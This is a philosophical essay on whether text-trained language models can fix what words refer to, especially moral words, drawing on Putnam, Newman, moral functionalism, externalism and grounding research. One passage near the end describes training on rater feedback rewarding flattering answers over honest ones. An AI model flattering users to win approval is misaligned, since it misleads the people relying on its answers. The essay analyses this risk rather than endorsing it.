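Quine's linguist has far better evidence than a language model trained on text, because she can see the rabbit and watch how people respond to it. Putnam's reinterpretations only have to preserve the truth values of sentences, so they can match "rabbit" with anything at all, while Quine's three candidates all stay close to the same animal. (Quine later used permutations as well.) Quine accepted that what a word refers to is fixed only relative to a scheme of translation, whereas Putnam thought such a result discredited the theory that led to it. Cameras and robot bodies would rule out many of Putnam's reinterpretations but not Quine's, though a system that protected undetached rabbit parts would in practice protect rabbits.

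### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach the sceptical conclusion with a different argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that an expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine Sita, who mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for the flying kind of bat and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to mean the equipment. Their interpretation makes her sentence true, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call what she said false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though a better interpretation was available. They extend the point from ambiguous words to all words, because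 any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and something has to determine which one a speaker is using. Someone who says "There is something in the boot" may mean footwear or part of a car, depending on whether she is speaking Canadian or British English.

The case for the second premise is weaker. Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that intentions can be implicit, but argue that a model's machinery cannot support even implicit ones, partly because a model gives "bat" the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the first step. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that each layer then revises the vector using the surrounding words, so "bat" in a sentence about caves soon has a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that because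 training only rewards predicting tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text), any beliefs a model has must be about tokens. Millière and Buckner call a very similar inference the "redescription fallacy", because it treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does.

Their most interesting argument does not depend on these details. Suppose a community speaks English\*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings, and its writings are the same as ours, string for string. A model trained on those writings would end up with the same weights and give the same answers. This applies Putnam's permutation argument to a training run, and it establishes that meanings affect the model only through the text. But if "poison" refers to soup in English\*, its speakers have to write warnings about soup and obituaries for those who ate it, unless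 the meanings of "warnings", "obituaries" and everything else shift to match. Such a shift is logically possible, but it is a further question whether a learner has to take it seriously as an account of why anyone wrote those strings.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend Putnam's point to logical words, which his permutations leave unchanged. Even if a model uses "and" in perfect agreement with the rules of logic, that does not make the word mean *and*, because an electrical circuit can follow the same truth table with "on" and "off" in place of "true" and "false". On their account, the meaning that people find in a model's answers is "ersatz", supplied by readers who treat the answers as if a competent speaker had written them. They accept that people can learn a great deal this way.

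### Whether the argument proves too much

If these arguments work against language models, they may also work against people, even though people do refer to things such as wallets. Putnam's permutation preserves the truth value of every sentence a person has ever spoken or thought. In a human version of the English\* case, everything that reaches a woman's senses stays the same while its distant causes change, and her brain develops in exactly the same way.

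Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, stresses that Putnam was not a sceptic about meaning and that readers often misunderstand him on this. Putnam's target was what Button calls external realism, the view that the world is largely independent of minds, that truth is a correspondence between words and things, and that even a theory that passed every possible test might be radically false. Putnam argued that anyone who accepts this view must also accept that words refer to nothing in particular, and that since this is absurd, we should reject the view. A sceptic about text who borrows his argument therefore has to explain why it does not apply to people too.

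The natural explanation is that premise 1 is false of people. A child hears "wallet" while looking at one and can reach out and take it. Newman similarly told Russell that people must know at least one relation directly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye appeal to intentions instead, but these only postpone the problem. They describe a speaker's implicit beliefs as internal units that correspond to things and whose properties vary systematically with theirs. Newman showed that some correspondence is always available, so something must make one the right one, presumably perception or history.

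Philosophers call Putnam's reply to proposals of this kind the "just more theory" manoeuvre. "Causal contact fixes reference" is itself a sentence, and a permutation can reinterpret "causal contact" too. Critics accuse him of begging the question, because they hold that causal contact itself fixes reference, however the sentence about it is interpreted. This seems right, and it secures reference for human speakers. It also makes the sceptic's position harder to defend, because causal chains run from wallets, through the people who write about them, to the corpus. The sceptic now has to explain why reading a million reports by people who saw a wallet doesn't count as contact when seeing one does.

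Van Fraassen's *Putnam's Paradox* identifies an unstated assumption in the original argument. Its example is a language whose only nonlogical word is "water", and a theory which states, for every number N, that at least N things are water and at least N things are not. The theory is consistent, but it is true only if infinitely many things are water. If the universe contains only finitely many water molecules, and every sample of water is a finite collection of them, the theory is false whenever "water" means water. Putnam can count it as true only by letting "water" mean something else, so he has to assume that nothing already fixes the word's meaning as water.

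Van Fraassen thinks that assumption makes no sense for someone speaking her own language. An English speaker cannot seriously wonder whether "water" refers to water, since she would be using the word to ask the question. She can wonder what a Thai word refers to, and the visitor in Bender's library can wonder the same, in her own language, about every word she reads. A model trained only on text has no other language, so comparing it to the visitor already assumes that it is a stranger to the words rather than a user of them.

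## The case that the pattern is enough to fix moral words

Votsis accepts Newman's theorem but denies that it makes knowledge of structure trivial. Suppose there is one pile of 133 objects and another of 123. Arithmetic gives the total, 256, without anyone looking at the piles. A person who counts the objects and reaches 256 has still learned something about them, and she could have miscounted. Votsis thinks structure works the same way. Set theory guarantees that a collection has relations of every structure its size allows. But a scientist who works out the structure of relations she has observed has singled out one of those structures, and she could have been wrong about it.

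The reply does not rule out every rival, as Votsis admits. If somebody painted a line between every two people in a group who know each other, "knows" and "has a painted line to" would link exactly the same pairs, and nobody could tell from the structure which relation a scientist had in mind. Drawing on Quine, Votsis argues that we can never eliminate every such rival, because explaining what a word refers to takes further words, which raise the same question. More observations only reduce the number of rivals. A structure drawn from observation therefore "must be enough", since nothing more is available.

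That may be true for making predictions, but it is less reassuring for anyone who has to act. If the paint washed off, a system that had taken the painted lines to be what mattered would repaint them, even though its designers wanted it to look after friendships.

Lopez-Paz (2026) takes a similar view of structure in *Against All Likelihood*, a paper on machine learning. He argues that training a language model to predict probable text can make it repeat popular falsehoods, and that a better sign of truth is whether an answer stays the same across different contexts. He draws on structural realists such as Poincaré and Worrall for the idea that objectivity lies in relations and mechanisms rather than in the objects they connect. He also uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Moritz Schlick, in which a surgeon swaps a person's optic and auditory nerves. The patient would hear light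 and see sound but could still discover the same laws of nature.

Lopez-Paz does not discuss Newman's objection. The omission hardly matters in Schlick's case, because the patient can still predict everything she could before. Someone whose ideas of good and bad were swapped would be much worse off. If we count value inversion as one of the changes of context, a test that kept only what survives the change would keep the fact that good and bad are opposites but lose which is which, and a value learner needs that fact most. Lopez-Paz grants that nobody has a general rule for choosing which changes should count. He also thinks that normative questions have no single objective core, and he points to a method that preserves people's different answers to them.

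### Meaning as a role among concepts

Bender and Koller argue that their octopus lacks meaning because it lacks reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that meaning does not depend on reference. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. They also understand "postage stamp", and a list of actual stamps would not explain how. A country could make its stamps out of glass or make them larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Something is a stamp, roughly, if one pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. On this view, a word's meaning is its conceptual role, which is how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts. Reference is an optional part of that role.

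Piantadosi and Hill add that someone who has the right relations can work out what a word refers to. This is plausible for stamps, since a person who knew a stamp's role could recognise a glass one by seeing that people were paying for it and using it to post letters. But if "pay", "letter" and "deliver" were also just words to her, she could recite the role perfectly and still not recognise a stamp.

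Piantadosi and Hill think text reveals these roles because people's concepts produced the text. A learner can therefore work back from the text to the concepts, as astronomers worked out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Russell made the same kind of assumption about perceptions and their causes. They also cite a 1980 mathematical result showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of a single quantity over time. Similarly, text might capture only a little of human thought but still allow a learner to recover much of it.

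The comparison is apt, but it also supports the sceptic. The mathematical method recovers a system's geometry only up to a smooth change of coordinates. It reproduces how the states are arranged, but doesn't identify which direction is temperature and which is pressure. The other example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It often leaves the right space for a zinc ion although it has never been shown one. But AlphaFold learned from measured positions of atoms, so its data were tied to physical space from the start.

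Moral words may still be the best place to try the theory. Piantadosi and Hill list "justice" among the words that have no discernible referent, and nobody learns the word by having justice pointed out to them. If some words get their whole meaning from their role among other concepts, moral words are probably among them.

### Values that explain other values

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that human values have an internal structure that most work on value learning ignores. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin almost certainly wants, such as staying healthy, and not from seeing how the cousin behaves around scorpions. People value many outcomes as means to others, so an observer who knows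 some of a person's values and beliefs can infer more of their values, including those about disasters that have never happened.

His formula for the value of an outcome *o* is

V(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Impact(*o*, *x*₁) + … + Impact(*o*, *x*ₙ),

where *r*(*o*) is the value *o* has for its own sake and *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ are the outcomes that *o* makes more or less likely. The impact of *o* on an outcome *x* is the expected value, as far as *x* is concerned, if *o* happens, minus the expected value if it does not:

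Impact(*o*, *x*) = [V(*x*)P(*x* | *o*) + V(¬*x*)P(¬*x* | *o*)] − [V(*x*)P(*x* | ¬*o*) + V(¬*x*)P(¬*x* | ¬*o*)].

Here P(*x* | *o*) is how likely the person thinks *x* is, given *o*, and ¬ means "not". His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose she values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks her risk is 10 per cent with the vaccine and 40 per cent without. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, its value to her is −10 − (−40) = 30.

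If we reverse the sign of everything Miriam values for its own sake, so that the flu is worth +100, vaccination comes out at 10 − 40 = −30. Every equation still holds, however large the web of values is, because each value is a weighted sum of the things the person values for their own sake, and reversing all of those reverses the sum. So the structure de Font-Reaulx describes stays the same when every value is reversed, as long as the person's beliefs don't change.

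He relies on more than the structure, since his observer also sees what Miriam does. If she is acting sensibly, getting the injection shows that she wants it, and together with her beliefs this shows that she does not want the flu. The structure alone cannot show whether she wants the vaccine, but once the observer knows that she does, the structure lets him infer her attitude to the flu, and then to whatever she wants her health for. A learner that starts with a few fixed terms can therefore use the structure to work out many others.

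### Moral functionalism

The most developed version of the idea for moral words is moral functionalism. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, hold that moral words get their meanings from their places in a theory they call folk morality. This is the body of ordinary beliefs about which acts are right or wrong, how to reason about them, and how people's moral opinions affect what they do. It has three kinds of clause:

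- Input clauses lead from nonmoral descriptions to moral ones. Killing is typically wrong, and inflicting suffering is bad.
- Internal role clauses connect moral descriptions with each other. One candidate is that a person ought to do whatever is morally best. Some philosophers think this demands too much, but they probably agree that doing what is best is always permissible.
- Output clauses lead from moral beliefs to behaviour. People who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

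Jackson and Pettit support moral functionalism by looking at how philosophers argue about utilitarianism, the view that people should always do what produces the most happiness. Critics say that utilitarianism would sometimes allow punishing the innocent, which concerns an input clause. They also say that people are sometimes permitted to do less than the best, which concerns an internal clause, and that nobody could live by utilitarianism, which concerns an output clause. If utilitarians could answer all these objections, it is hard to see what else they would have to show. Moral functionalism explains why, since they would have shown that their theory satisfies the clauses that, on this account, give moral words their meaning.

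To turn folk morality into a definition, Jackson and Pettit use Ramsey's method. Let T(M₁, …, Mₙ) be the whole theory as one long sentence, where M₁, …, Mₙ are all the moral terms. Its Ramsey sentence is

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T(x₁, …, xₙ).

If xᵢ is the variable that replaced "right", the definition is

*y* is right if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [*y* has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ)].

To be right is to have the property that fills the place of "right" in folk morality. A simple folk morality might contain four clauses: keeping a promise is usually right, killing is usually wrong, nothing is both right and wrong, and people who believe an act is right tend to do it. An act *y* is right if and only if there are two properties, F and G, such that *y* has F, keeping a promise usually has F, killing usually has G, nothing has both, and people who believe an act has F tend to do it.

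The part of this definition after "if and only if" contains no moral words, but it keeps "promise", "killing", "believe" and "do" as fixed terms. Without them, the definition would face Newman's objection. Even with them, many properties could serve as F, such as being either a kept promise or a compliment. Real folk morality is much longer and would exclude most of these. Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan* ("Canberra Plan" is a nickname for this method of definition), adds that the method normally requires a single set of properties that fits the theory, or nearly fits it. Jackson and Pettit also want moral words to pick out real properties, so that wrong acts have something in common besides the fact that "wrong" applies to them. Newman showed how easily one can construct a relation that is real in this sense, so they probably also need a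 restriction to natural properties.

Some people object that "wrong" keeps the same meaning while people argue about whether killing is always wrong, so its meaning can't depend on how the argument ends. Jackson and Pettit ask what else could settle the meaning. They argue that an intention to use the word as other people do can't settle it, because "samenesses and differences underdetermine what the samenesses and differences hold between". A sceptic could make the same point about language models. Jackson and Pettit answer that the input and output clauses tie the network of moral terms to things outside it.

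According to Jackson and Pettit, parents teach children moral words by pointing to examples of good and bad behaviour, explaining which features make them so, and showing what a moral judgment calls for. Children encounter the behaviour itself, whereas a learner trained only on text receives the same lessons as strings, in which the meaning of "killing" is no more fixed than that of "wrong".

So moral functionalism makes the sceptic's problem smaller but does not solve it. Almost all philosophers agree that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some nonmoral way. If a system knows what killing, promising and suffering are, and has learned folk morality from text, it needs no separate link between "wrong" and the world. Moral words would then be no harder to learn from text than ordinary ones.

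### Four words and their symmetries

A very small moral vocabulary shows how much difference a fixed term makes. It has four words, "good", "bad", "ought" and "ought-not", and two relations, opposition and support. Good and bad are opposites, and so are ought and ought-not. Good supports ought, meaning that if an act is good, that counts towards its being something people ought to do. Bad supports ought-not in the same way.

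The four words good, bad, ought and ought-not can be rearranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, including leaving them all in place. Only 8 of these keep opposites opposite, because the two pairs can either trade places or stay put, and each pair can be either way round (2 × 2 × 2). Support runs only from good and bad to ought and ought-not, so the pairs cannot trade places, which leaves 4 ways. Swapping only good and bad would make bad support ought, and swapping only ought and ought-not would make good support ought-not, both of which are false. The two that remain are the identity, which moves nothing, and the inversion, which swaps good with bad and ought with ought-not.

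We can now add one output clause, that people tend to do what they judge they ought to do, with "do" fixed to refer to observable behavior. This clause links "ought" to behavior but not "ought-not", so the two can't be exchanged. Since "good" supports "ought", "good" and "bad" can't be exchanged either. The identity, which maps every term to itself, is then the only mapping that preserves the pattern.

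Adding more vocabulary does not necessarily have the same effect. Suppose we add "pleasure" and "suffering", which are opposites, and say that pleasure makes things good and suffering makes them bad. Six words can change places in 720 ways, and again exactly two preserve every relation. The inversion now swaps pleasure and suffering as well. Adding a thousand more mirror-image pairs would leave the same two symmetries, unless at least one of the words were fixed.

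The pattern itself can break the symmetry between "ought" and "ought-not" if it contains a word with no mirror image. If people feel guilt about doing what they ought not to do, and no feeling is related to "ought" in the same way, then swapping the two terms changes the pattern, even though nothing outside it fixes the meaning of "guilt". The logic of obligation may contain an asymmetry too. On most views nobody can be obliged to be in both Paris and Rome at noon, but a person can be obliged to stay away from both. Swapping the terms makes this false. Ordinary moral language probably has many such irregularities. Experiments would have to test whether real learners pick them up, and Putnam's reinterpretations would remain possible even if they did.

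The philosopher Michael Smith had raised a problem for definitions of this kind in *The Moral Problem* (1994), which he called the permutation problem. His main example was colour. Suppose we collect truisms about colours, such as that orange is more like red than green is, and that red things look red to normal people in normal light. If we then replace every colour word with a variable, the definition of "red" may fit yellow just as well, since yellow things look yellow in normal light and orange resembles yellow too. Smith feared that such definitions might also fail to distinguish moral terms from one another, because people explain those terms largely through other moral terms.

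For colours, the remedy is to mention things that have them, such as blood and lemons, and moral functionalism's input clauses do the same for right and wrong. This works only to the extent that the clauses avoid moral and other normative terms. In a 1998 book that Robinson discusses, Jackson suggests that a property's value depends on whether it is rational to desire it. He recognises that "rational" must not just mean "moral". If it did, or if people could explain it only through words like "reason" and "ought", the account would still be circular.

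### The practical role of "ought"

Another way to break the symmetry is to look at how moral judgments motivate the people who make them. *The Refined Moral Problem* (Smith, 2023) restates the earlier book's principle that, other things being equal, someone who judges it right to do something is motivated to do it. Judging an act wrong does not motivate anyone to do it in this way. So it seems we can tell "right" from "wrong", and "ought" from "ought-not", by looking at which judgments motivate people to do the acts they judge.

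Ralph Wedgwood has tried to build a theory of reference on this idea. *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts* (Sinclair 2017) sets out and criticises his theory. Wedgwood proposes one basic rule for the concept "better for me to do now". Anyone who accepts that *x* is better than *y* in this sense is committed to intending to do *x* rather than *y*, if she does either. The concept then refers to whatever relation guarantees that the intention is correct exactly when the judgment is. That relation holds between *x* and *y* when it is correct to prefer doing *x* and a mistake to prefer doing *y*.

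The rule separates "better" from "worse", because a person who thinks that *x* is worse has no such commitment to doing it. But this works only if the rule links "better" to the act of intending, not just to the word. If a learner only reads that "better" goes with "intend" and "worse" goes with "avoid", the inversion can swap "intend" and "avoid" too, as it swapped pleasure and suffering. For Wedgwood, having the concept means being disposed to follow the rule oneself. A system that only predicts text could learn everything people have written about the rule without having that disposition. If a developer builds an agent that chooses whichever option it marks as better, the mark does guide action, but the agent could still mark the wrong options.

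Sinclair raises a similar objection to Wedgwood. The rule takes a person from one state of mind to another, so somebody could follow it faithfully while being insensitive to everything around her, calling any option better for no reason and always intending accordingly. It is hard to see why her concept should refer to a property of the world. Sinclair compares it to "not", which gets its meaning from its place in reasoning but doesn't name anything. He concludes that moral concepts are distinguished by their ties to motivation and do not refer to real properties. Even if Wedgwood's theory is right, it defines the reference of "better" by which preferences are correct, and a system that needed to learn human values would already have to know which ones are.

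Robinson finds a similar gap in moral functionalism. If we defined "electron" by its place in physics, the output clauses would be about what electrons do, but nearly all of Jackson's output clauses are about what people do when they *judge* that something is right. Judging a man dangerous makes people cautious whether or not he is dangerous, so their caution shows little about what danger is. Clauses about beliefs also violate a requirement set by the philosopher David Lewis, whose method Jackson follows, that replacing a term in the theory with another term for the same thing must not make the theory false. Even if being right and producing the most happiness were the same property, someone might be eager to do what she believes is right and indifferent to what she believes would produce the most happiness.

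The practical role of "ought" therefore seems to settle its direction (it is the word for acts people are drawn to do) much better than it settles which acts it applies to. Eklund's *Normative Concepts* describes the reverse case, a word with the same reference as "right" but none of its practical role. Martians notice that humans use the word "right" and introduce their own word, "thgir", for whatever property "right" stands for. They take a purely scientific interest in which acts are thgir and never recommend anything on that basis. Eklund infers that what makes a concept normative is not the property it stands for, and he is inclined to think that it is the concept's role in deliberation and action. A system could likewise sort acts into right and wrong as well as the Martians do without caring which acts are right.

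Some concepts may also have the same practical role as ours but a different reference. Eklund calls these normative counterparts. Suppose a community's word "ought\*" guides their decisions just as "ought" guides ours, but applies to somewhat different acts. This would be impossible if practical role fixed reference, as Wedgwood thinks. Theories like Jackson's allow it, and critics who use the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment count that against them. Eklund is more interested in what to do if such concepts exist. We might ask whether we ought to use "ought" or "ought\*", and find that we ought to use "ought". But the other community can ask whether they ought\* to use "ought\*", and the answer may be that they ought\*. The question of which word to use is hard even to state without favouring one side. If a value learner ended up with an exact inversion of our values, that would be easy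 to notice, but one that ended up with "ought\*" might agree with its users about most things and be just as sincere where it disagreed.

### People with different networks

The same problem arises within a single community. In one of Robinson's dialogues, one speaker thinks that euthanasia is always wrong, because for him what is right must hold human life sacred. The other thinks that it is often right, because for her rightness depends on well-being, suffering and autonomy. If the meaning of "right" is its place in a network of beliefs, the two speakers mean different things by it, because their networks differ. Each may then be saying something true without contradicting the other, like two people arguing about whether players may punch the ball in "football" when one means Australian rules and the other means soccer. But the two speakers do disagree about euthanasia, so this can't be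 the right account of their argument.

Jackson answers that moral words get their meaning from "mature folk morality", the theory that people would arrive at after enough debate and reflection. Robinson replies that people also disagree about what counts as good reflection, so different groups might arrive at different theories. Since nobody now knows which group they would end up in, nobody could tell whether a moral disagreement they were having was real. He also doubts that a theory nobody yet holds can determine what people mean today. Jackson and Pettit hope people will converge on one theory, but they admit that there may be several mature moralities, in which case some apparent disagreements would be merely verbal. They consider this a significant drawback, but argue that any theory of moral language has to allow for the possibility.

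Robinson prefers to split a moral concept into the conditions in which a person applies it and what follows when she does, including her feelings and actions. The two people arguing about euthanasia have different conditions for "right", but the same things follow from it in their lives. Their conditions compete to control those consequences, so the argument matters to them even if neither is making a mistake that the other could demonstrate.

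A large corpus contains the writings of both of them and of millions of others. A learner that merged all their networks would get one that perhaps nobody holds. If it kept the networks separate, it would learn more, but it would need a reason to act on one rather than another, and the pattern of the text does not provide that reason.

People's moral words can also be a poor guide to their own values. Robinson mentions Huckleberry Finn, who says he knew very well he had "done wrong" by protecting Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck uses "wrong" just as the people who raised him would. A learner that went by his vocabulary would conclude that he valued returning Jim to his owner, but Mark Twain's readers can tell from his actions that he didn't.

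## The case that words keep their link to the world

Moral functionalists look for the meaning of a moral word in its connections with other words and with behaviour, while externalists about reference look at where the word came from. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that a speaker can refer to something even if she has never encountered it and is badly mistaken about it, because her community's use of the word traces back to it. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this idea to language models.

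Their main example is a student called Luke, who knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from the false sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". It was Kurt Gödel who proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his one substantial belief about "Peano" is true only of Gödel. This is because the name reached Luke through a chain of speakers that began with Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anybody, because no such chain leads to the ants.

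Putnam made a similar point about substances. Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that its rivers are filled with a compound called XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets believed the same things about what they called "water", yet each community's word referred to the liquid around it. The two planets could have produced identical libraries. A sceptic concludes that the text of a library does not determine what its words refer to. An externalist can agree, but holds that every actual library comes from one planet or the other, and that this origin determines what its words refer to.

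If externalism is right, the second premise of the argument reconstructed from Newman's theorem is false, and the learner's words do not work as variables. Luke's beliefs do not settle what "Peano" refers to either, but the name still refers to Peano when he uses it.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a language model refers depends on whether it belongs to the speech community. They do not claim to have shown that language models do refer. Membership may require drawing the usual inferences from a word, but language models are best at connections between words. It may also require an intention to use words as the community does. They doubt that this intention has to be an explicit thought, since small children refer to things without having views about speech communities. They leave open whether a model can have even an implicit intention of this kind.

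Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a text can refer even if whatever produced it has no intentions. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a photocopier and is copied by accident, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. A program that copied single words at random from a library would also produce words that refer, but not meaningful sentences, because nothing in the process would connect the words to one another. A slightly better program, which copied a sentence and replaced the name in it with another, might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald think much of what language models write inherits its meaning in roughly this way. This doesn't explain cases where a model makes up a new name for a new thing, since no source used that name for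 that thing. They take these cases as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, at least if having beliefs means behaving in ways that beliefs explain well.

Reference requires little understanding on this account, which limits how much it can help with value learning. A photocopy of a sermon against cruelty is about cruelty, but the photocopier has not learned any part of human values. Luke's case is more worrying, because he refers to Peano while being wrong about him. A model could likewise use "good" to refer to goodness and believe that cruelty is good. Externalism would make value inversion a mistake about what is good rather than about what words mean, but the inversion would do just as much harm.

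A word's link to the world gives the learner something to be wrong about, and so something to investigate. People referred to water for thousands of years before chemists found out what it was. Putnam pointed out that many people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches by "beech", because they mean whatever tree experts mean. A model that used "good" in this deferential way would have a reason to keep investigating. It could consult a botanist about beeches, but for "good" it would first have to decide whom to consult, and people disagree about that partly because they disagree about what is good.

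### Grounding inside the model

The question so far has been what a model's words refer to, but a system that acts on human values also needs internal states that are about the right things. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a vector inside a model could be about anything outside it. They argue that, of the several kinds of link researchers call "grounding", only referential grounding, a link to the thing itself, solves the problem. The other kinds include links from a word to other words, to sensory records and to entries in a database. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that only referential grounding would solve the problem but thinks it remains unsolved.

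The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding:

- the internal state carries information about the thing, through a suitable causal chain;
- a history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

The second condition comes from biology. Hearts make a noise and pump blood, but their function is to pump, because pumping kept the ancestors of today's animals alive. Some neurons in the visual system likewise have the function of detecting edges. If such a neuron fires when there is no edge, it has made an error, whereas a state that merely correlated with edges could not be wrong about them.

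Language models can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a model as part of the same chain of communication. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) adds that the link to the world survives training because people leave traces in the relations among words when they refer to things, and training can turn those traces into stable numerical relations inside the model.

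For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on human feedback. If raters prefer accurate answers, training keeps the internal states that help the model give them, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. They argue more tentatively that prediction alone can sometimes be enough. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of games of the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its internal activity that recorded which player's piece, if any, was on each square. When they altered the activity to change whose piece was on a square, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. The network was never shown a board, but keeping track of one was an efficient way to predict the moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this only in limited domains, since few subjects have rules as strict as Othello's.

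When Coelho Mollo and Millière summarised the paper on a philosophy blog, a reader objected that engineers also tune the simple controllers that keep a machine at a set level. By the same standard, a controller's states would seem to be about what it controls. Coelho Mollo and Millière can probably accept this, because they claim only that a model's states have content, not that the model understands anything.

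### Structure that explains success

Coelho Mollo and Millière start from causes and add a history of selection. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) starts from structure instead. He cites Newman's paper for the point that structural matches are too common for a match alone to make something a representation. Williams therefore also requires that the system exploit the match in a way that explains its success at some task.

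This requirement has two parts. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. Slight differences in colour among someone's neurons might match some pattern in her surroundings, but nothing in her brain responds to those differences. Second, the system must succeed *because* the internal relation matches the external one. Distances among the states of a frog's brain might by chance match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, but that match would not help the frog catch flies.

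Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when a language model answered a question about Poland's capital, certain layers added a vector that changed "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model was about to answer "China" tended to produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so the mechanism is clearly more complicated than this, but the model still seems to use a relation between vectors.

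The second part is harder to show, because a model's states may match the world only by matching the text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to state the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams determines a model's task by what its training reinforced. A frog snaps at small black moving things, but the habit persists because enough of them were food, so the frog fails when it catches a pellet. Prediction training reinforces probable text, whether or not it is true. Human feedback reinforces answers that raters find helpful and honest, so Williams concludes that this training gives the model a task that depends on facts about the world.

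Suppose researchers found a direction inside a model that ordered acts from worst to best, much as people do. It might correspond to how good the acts are, how warmly people write about them, or how raters mark answers that recommend them. To decide between such possibilities, Williams proposes altering the model's internal arrangement to match one possibility more closely and the others less closely, and seeing which change most improves the model's performance. But researchers would have to measure performance by the standard set in training. That standard is probable text for a model trained only on text, and the most direct candidate for a model trained on feedback is the raters' approval.

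Williams, and Coelho Mollo and Millière, could reply that the raters themselves respond to honesty and harm, so their approval passes that standard on to the model. That seems right where raters judge well. If they systematically prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, training rewards the flattery. The model's training history then fits two descriptions, that it failed at honesty or that it succeeded at winning approval. The frog's history is clearer, because natural selection worked against frogs that ate pellets, whereas nothing in the training penalizes a model for an error that its raters share.

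### Images, robots and tools

Leading models now train on images as well as text, and many act through software tools. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. They doubt that a model such as CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, has such grounding, because nothing in its training gives its states the function of tracking anything beyond patterns in pixels. They also imagine a model trained on complete recordings of people's sensory input and muscle activity. This model would have far more information about the world than any text contains, but it would only be predicting other people's experiences.

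SayCan, a robot system from 2022, used a language model to break spoken requests into steps. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so on this account the robot gave it no new link to the world. RT-2, which was trained on both images and robot actions, is a better candidate for such a link. Training kept the internal states that helped the robot do what someone had asked, and that success depended on actual objects. Tools could have a similar effect if training uses their results, such as whether a program the model wrote runs or crashes, which doesn't depend on a rater's opinion.

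All this should help with words like "wallet" and "take". If moral functionalists are right, it should also help with "wrong", because cameras and robot arms could fix what "killing" and "suffering" refer to. But a recording of a man picking up a wallet doesn't show whether the owner asked him to fetch it. Moral judgements also have no obvious equivalent of the crashing program, so the training signal for them still comes from people's opinions.

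Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's internal states may have content that matches no human concept. Training might lead a model to track some feature that is useful for prediction or reward and overlaps with what people call "harm" without being the same. Its internal states would then represent something in the world, even though its concepts differed from ours.

### Moral Twin Earth

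The philosopher Richard Boyd extended the causal account to moral words in the 1980s. On his view, "good" refers to whatever property regulates people's use of the word, meaning that over time the property tends to make what they say about goodness more nearly true. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Suppose that on Earth a consequentialist theory describes the property that regulates "right", so that whether an act is right depends on how much good it does. People on Moral Twin Earth use "right" as we do, to advise and criticise each other and to decide what to do. But they feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily, and a theory of duties describes the property that regulates their word.

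A visitor from Earth and a local consider whether to break a promise to one person to help five. The visitor calls breaking it right and the local calls it wrong. If Boyd's account is correct, they are not disagreeing, because their words stand for different properties, like the two words for water. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly wrong. Learning that Twin Earth's "water" is XYZ ends an Earthling's dispute about whether the rivers contain water, but learning what regulates their moral words does not end the dispute about the promise, because the two speakers still have to decide whether to break it.

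If Horgan and Timmons are right, a model inherits the wrong kind of link from its corpus for moral words. The two speakers share the role that "right" plays in their decisions, but a system that only predicts text does not use the word to decide anything. Some philosophers doubt the intuition, including Janice Dowell, who has argued that people's reactions to the case are poor evidence because competent English speakers have no special authority about words in an imaginary language. If Dowell is correct, a causal account could still be true, in which case the model's "right" would refer to whatever regulates the word on Earth.

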